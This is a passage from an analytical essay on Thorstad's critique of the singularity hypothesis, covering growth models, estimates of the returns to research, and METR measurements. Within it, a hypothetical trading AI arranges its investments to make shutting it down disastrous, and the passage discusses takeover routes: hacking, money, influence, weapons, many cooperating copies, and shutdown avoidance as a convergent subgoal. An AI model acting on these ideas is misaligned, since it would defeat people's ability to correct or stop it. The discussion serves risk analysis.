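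Thorstad leaves out at least two of the detailed suggestions in Bostrom's chapter, though he believes he has covered them all. Bostrom argues that promising results would attract more researchers and money, so effort would rise even before the crossover. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on the scale of all possible minds. If so, AI could cross the human range quickly without any change in its rate of progress. Both points make a rapid move past the human level more plausible, though neither shows that growth would continue for several orders of magnitude.

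Thorstad's last objection is that Bostrom misreads Moore's law. Bostrom's explosive example assumes that intelligence doubled every 18 months under constant effort, which he calls roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that intelligence did not double with hardware capacity, and that effort was not constant because chip research rose eighteen-fold. He does not mention an endnote in which Bostrom concedes that inputs rose. Bostrom adds there that an 18-month doubling in performance per unit of input may still be plausible once software is included, but he gives no data.

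Thorstad concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware gains has been rising. The effort needed for each doubling has risen, but recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed for each additional unit. At a doubling every two years, transistor numbers rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If effort rose eighteen-fold over that period, the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Recalcitrance was then roughly inversely proportional to capacity to the power of 0.8. It fell more slowly than Bostrom assumed, but fast enough to keep growth hyperbolic in his model.

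So the model still predicts an explosion after correcting the figure for effort, and Thorstad has to rely on his claim that intelligence rises more slowly than hardware capacity. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of capacity, each doubling of capacity adds the same amount of intelligence, and recalcitrance did rise eighteen-fold. If intelligence grows with the square root of capacity, recalcitrance still fell by a factor of almost 100, and the model still predicts an explosion. Bostrom's historical argument fails because he has not justified treating capacity as intelligence. But the history of Moore's law doesn't count against an explosion as clearly as Thorstad suggests.

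### What Thorstad concludes about AI risk and policy

Thorstad concludes that substantial confidence in the singularity hypothesis is currently inappropriate. He applies this first to hopeful predictions. People who expect a singularity soon may pay to have their brains scanned or frozen, hoping someone will later upload their minds to a computer. Slower progress makes this less likely to work, because the preservation may fail or the company may go out of business before uploading is possible. Slower progress also makes windfall clauses less urgent, though he still considers them important. These agreements bind technology companies to share profits above a certain level.

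Thorstad mainly targets the argument for existential catastrophe that he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The argument combines the singularity hypothesis with two claims about goals. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for most final goals. In this argument, an intelligence explosion would put one system far ahead of everyone else, and that system could then enforce goals that are bad for people.

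Thorstad says that without an explosion, an advocate faces three hurdles. The first is to explain how one system would come to dominate the world, since slower progress gives rivals time to compete and people time to react. Bostrom's own history of technology races supports this. He estimates that for six technologies, including nuclear bombs and satellites, the leading superpower was 1 to 60 months ahead of its nearest rival. Such a lead could be decisive if takeoff lasted days, but probably not if it lasted decades.

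The second hurdle is showing how AI could gain enough power to destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that AI could take control through more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad wants a much more detailed account of how these abilities would lead to such an outcome. He points out that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

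The third hurdle is urgency. If the danger is distant, safety methods designed for today's AI may not work on its successors, just as methods for earlier rule-based programs may be useless for today's neural networks. Future generations may also know more and have more money to spend on the problem. In his interview with Haimes, Thorstad argues for concentrating on current problems, such as poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

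### Danger without an explosion

Thorstad doesn't deny that AI could be dangerous without ever improving itself. He commends attempts to argue for existential risk without the singularity hypothesis, and says only that people who make these arguments have more to prove. How much more depends on whether the three hurdles are as difficult as he thinks.

Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat the danger of power-seeking AI separately from the singularity hypothesis. They see far exceeding our abilities as only one way for AI to gain power. AI could also gain power through numbers, because software is easy to copy and a large population of capable systems could hold a lot of power together. People might also hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, for example when armies let AI control their drones.

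These possibilities weaken the first requirement, because no single system has to outgrow all the others if many systems act together or if people put them in charge. But Bales and colleagues say that a large number of systems would be powerful if they cooperated, and anyone making this argument has to give reasons to expect cooperation. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than rival models built by different companies.

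The second hurdle is harder to get past. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* imagined a trading system that arranges its investments so that shutting it down would be a disaster for many powerful financial firms. Such a system would not need general intelligence to make itself very hard to stop. But being hard to stop is far from being able to end human civilization, and the example doesn't explain how the system would gain that ability. Thorstad is right to ask for that explanation, although a gradual and irreversible transfer of control would require less destructive power than extinction.

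The third hurdle is the weakest, because doubts about growth beyond the human level are not evidence about when AI will reach that level. In a 2023 survey cited by Bales and colleagues, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that superhuman general-purpose AI would arrive by 2047. In January 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected human-level AI in 2032. AI has advanced quickly since then. If capable systems arrive within a few years and then improve only slowly, people would still have to decide soon how many copies to run and how much control to give them.

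## Replies, growth models and measurements, 2024 to 2026

### When each doubling is harder than the last

In the second post of his blog series, Thorstad writes that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, "the pace of doubling will steadily slow", even if self-improving AI does all the research. A commenter under Kruus's *Summary* rightly objected to this sentence. The time a doubling takes depends on both the effort it needs and the effort available, and recursive self-improvement raises the available effort too.

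Suppose AI does the research, and AI that is twice as good does twice as much of it, so research effort doubles whenever the technology doubles. If each doubling needs 1.5 times the effort of the one before, it takes 1.5/2 = 0.75 times as long. If it needs 2.5 times the effort, it takes 1.25 times as long. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the first and slows down in the second. If each doubling needs exactly twice the effort of the one before, they all take the same time. Economists usually describe this with the returns to research, the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The returns are above one when each doubling needs less than twice the effort. In the table below, the first doubling always takes a year.

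| Effort for each doubling, relative to the last | Returns to research | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 times | About 5 | 0.57 times | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.7 | 0.75 times | 3.8 years |
| 2 times | 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 2.5 times | 0.76 | 1.25 times | 33 years |

The top row comes from Thorstad's example. Semiconductor research productivity fell eighteen-fold over 43 years, while transistor numbers doubled about 21.5 times, so each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the last. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord describes a toy model that Solomonoff published in 1985, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Adding the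 14% increase in effort per doubling delays this only to about 4.7 years.

People did the research in the chip industry, so doubling the number of transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers. The dispute is therefore about whether research effort would grow with the technology once AI does the research. Thorstad's figures on drugs, crops and chips can't settle this, because they all come from fields with human researchers.

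The same commenter thought that the best arguments for the hypothesis don't depend on measuring intelligence. If AI research keeps lowering the price of a year of researcher-equivalent work fast enough, the amount of research can grow hyperbolically. This would show that AI could do orders of magnitude more intellectual work, which the commenter thought was enough for most practical purposes. The commenter admitted that it would not show that machines will be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

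### The economists' version, May 2024

Sevilla, of Epoch AI, raised the same issue two months after *Philosophical Studies* accepted Thorstad's article. Commenting under Harris's *Summary*, he suspected that Thorstad had conflated a fast takeoff with a slower one that is still hyperbolic. He said that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth, even with strong diminishing returns to innovation, if AI can do most economically useful tasks and economic output can be turned into more AI workers. The second condition creates the feedback, because more workers produce more output, which pays for more workers. Human labour lacks this feedback, since doubling a country's income doesn't double its population.

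Thorstad, who treats economic growth as a separate subject, answered that economists generally regard the idea of an "economic singularity" as fringe. He advised Sevilla's institute to publish in a leading economics journal if it wanted to change their minds. Matthew Barnett replied that he saw no distinction between an economic and a technological singularity, because economists generally believe that innovation is the main cause of long-term growth. Greenblatt doubted that trying to persuade economists was worth the time, since he expected their real objection to be that the idea sounds crazy.

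Harris gave a better defence of the distinction than Thorstad did. The main reason to expect explosive economic growth is that AI might do all the work people do now, which would not require it to be clever enough to overpower everyone. Owen Cotton-Barratt preferred a definition between these two, in which the economy grows more than tenfold within a decade, or about 26% a year. He thought people could remain easily in control during such growth.

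Sevilla's mathematical point holds even if economic growth and AI research are treated as separate subjects. The equations that let output grow hyperbolically despite diminishing returns apply to both, so diminishing returns count against an intelligence explosion only if they are strong enough to outweigh the feedback.

### The weak and strong hypotheses

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, and Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, defend the hypothesis against its critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. Kirk-Giannini (2025) announced the paper that July, saying that there are better arguments for the hypothesis, and fewer good ones against it, than many philosophers assume.

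The paper describes the singularity hypothesis as predicting a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. This is looser than Thorstad's definition, which requires accelerating growth and a discontinuity in human history. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a weak version from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments for it and is less vulnerable to the objections. The other half of the paper defends the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

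Thorstad rejected the move to a weaker claim in his interview with Haimes, recorded in October 2025. He used "weak singularity hypothesis" to mean the claim that AI will improve until it reaches roughly human level, with no commitment to accelerating growth or to intelligence orders of magnitude beyond ours. He said this is an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion, and that people were using the word "weak" to back away from what they had said before. He attributed this move to people on the internet, so it isn't clear whether he had Kirk-Giannini and Davidson in mind.

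Thorstad has a good case about the history, since Chalmers did argue for AI++. However, Good's original passage gives no figures, so a weaker version without large multiples is not entirely new. More importantly, showing that a claim is new doesn't show that it is false or harmless. If the weaker version is nearly as dangerous as the strong one, people who accept Thorstad's whole paper still have most of their original reason to worry.

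Thorstad argues that people who disown the singularity hypothesis often still need it. Many longtermists think that existential risk is perhaps 10% or 20% this century but will then fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low for about a billion years. They need the fall because, if the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have only about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries, leaving little long-term future to protect. Thorstad says that the most popular explanation for the fall is that extremely intelligent AI will remove the remaining risks, and that AI could become that powerful only through a singularity. This is a problem for some longtermists, but not for someone who only wants to avoid a catastrophe this century.

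He was also disheartened by *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. He thought they were capable of serious research but found on close inspection that the arguments "really weren't there". He acknowledged that Epoch AI and some people at the funder Open Philanthropy had built growth models that compete with his view, but said he had more often seen people try to redefine the hypothesis. He plans to combine his criticism of the singularity with his other objections in a book, *Beyond Longtermism*.

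### Estimates of the returns to research

The competing models mostly start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive, because ideas get harder to find. If L stays fixed, growth is slower than exponential, as Thorstad would expect.

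Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power C, and let A be the efficiency with which it uses that computing power. The amount of labour becomes L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower otherwise. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, so this is the same condition as in the table above. Davidson has called hyperbolic growth with a fixed stock of computing power a "software-only singularity".

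*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a study by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) as the most detailed evidence on the returns to software research. The results suggest that these returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but are not conclusive. The median AI researcher in a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) was also doubtful, giving a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines matching people at every task.

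*Rebooting the Singularity* also uses estimates from Erdil and colleagues, and an online discussion of the draft showed how easy they are to get wrong. A commenter noticed that the lower end of one interval should have been 0.82, not 0.082, and read the central estimate for linear programming, a type of optimization problem, as 1.077 instead of 1.51. Kirk-Giannini acknowledged two errors. He said he had meant to use a simpler estimate of 1.66, which he considered less prone to modelling errors. The corrected interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42, which is compatible with both acceleration and slowdown.

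The paper's model also assumes by default that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. If the useful number rose more slowly, for example as effective computing power to the power of γ, progress would accelerate only if γ times the returns were greater than one. Returns of 1.66 would then be too low if γ were below about 0.6. The earlier disagreement about whether copies of one AI researcher are as useful as different people is about the value of γ, so it could reverse the result.

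*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates progress that makes AI cheaper to run from progress that makes it more capable. In its model, a software intelligence explosion can occur only if the returns to both kinds of progress exceed one.

| Kind of progress | Baseline estimate of returns | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
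| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

The paper warns that these shares are not probabilities of an explosion, because they depend on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Central estimates from other studies of software all lie between 0.8 and 4. Both intervals include one, so by the usual standards of empirical research, the data do not rule out either outcome.

Returns just above one would not speed up growth much in practice, either. With returns of 1.07 in the simple model, each doubling takes about 96% as long as the one before. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, a doubling would still take 64% as long as at the start. With returns of 3.45, it would take less than 1% as long. Thorstad is therefore right that nobody has established the growth rates the hypothesis needs, but these estimates are too high to support his statement that the balance of evidence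 is against those rates.

### How fast can a round get?

In August 2026, Ord doubted a different part of these models. He says that Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) consider AI that does research as well as people do, and use the variable A for its computational efficiency. This avoids measuring intelligence, but Ord says it describes an explosion in efficiency or labour rather than intelligence. He considers it roughly a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

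Ord's main objection is that differential equations treat improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one. Real AI systems improve in rounds, and a better system has to be built before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

If dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in months, A reaches infinity after one month. If A instead increases by A² only at the end of each month, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. Ord finds it very unlikely that the time per round of improvement can shrink towards zero, as reaching infinity in finite time would require. Developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades, and a better training process can take months. AI can revise the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from doing only that to run out quickly.

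Ord's point undermines Thorstad's description of the hypothesis to Haimes, which equated faster-than-exponential growth with growth that reaches infinity. In the example above, A never becomes infinite but still passes a thousand in the fourth month.

Ord suggests that progress is more likely to be exponential while people do the research, then accelerate as AI takes over and the rounds of research get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off as it approaches some limit. The available data, the type of chip or the type of algorithm might set that limit well short of anything like perfect intelligence.

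Whether the accelerating phase would satisfy Thorstad's definition depends on how much each round adds to A. If rounds start at six months and each is 10% shorter than the last until they reach a minimum of about two weeks, the phase lasts 24 rounds, or about four and a half years. Over that time, A increases about 17-million-fold if each round doubles it, but only about tenfold if each round adds 10%. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would provide the length of each round but not the gain in A.

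He also warns that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and it stayed at that speed, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. Thorstad would not call that accelerating growth, but people would have a tenth of the time to react to each advance.

### METR's measurements

METR published three findings in November 2026 that bear on different parts of Thorstad's argument. As Ord explains, no such data can settle whether growth goes to infinity, because that depends on the whole course of the process and returns are measured over only a limited range. Measurements taken near the start are also weak evidence of whether growth will last for several orders of magnitude.

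In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would raise them a thousandfold in three years. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These measurements are the best answer so far to Thorstad's request, in his argument about computing power, for a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially.

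The rise so far is about 27-fold, which is less than one and a half orders of magnitude, and the comparison is approximate because the tasks changed. A constant doubling time also does not meet Thorstad's stricter requirement that growth accelerate.

Ord's more basic objection to the measure is that very large multiples of the time horizon need not be large multiples of intelligence. He compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If an AI system makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate, it would fail about 2.5% of one-hour tasks with a horizon of 27 hours, and about 1.3% with a horizon of 54 hours. With an infinite horizon it would never fail at tasks of this kind, but it could still be bad at learning from few examples, or at other things the tasks don't test.

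The second finding, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), is an estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. If so, the feedback that the semiconductor industry lacked has begun, and it currently more than offsets any increase in the difficulty of finding new ideas. This is the most direct evidence against Thorstad's expectation that diminishing returns would slow self-improvement, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

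One doubling of the rate of progress is accelerated growth in Thorstad's sense, not accelerating growth. To support the singularity hypothesis, the rate would have to stay high or keep rising through many further doublings of capability. The restriction to well-specified tasks also matters, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks performance may level off where it can't.

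METR's third finding uses data from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) on the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, and lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown, so the result counts against the idea that AI was already running into diminishing returns or a bottleneck in this part of the work. We can't tell from the loss figures alone how much of the change came from AI doing research and how much from more computing power or better data.

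The faster decline has lasted less than a year, and loss could not measure several orders of magnitude of progress anyway. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity can't fall below one, so a model that started at three could improve by at most a factor of three. In practice it would improve by less, because even a perfect model could not predict some of what programmers write.
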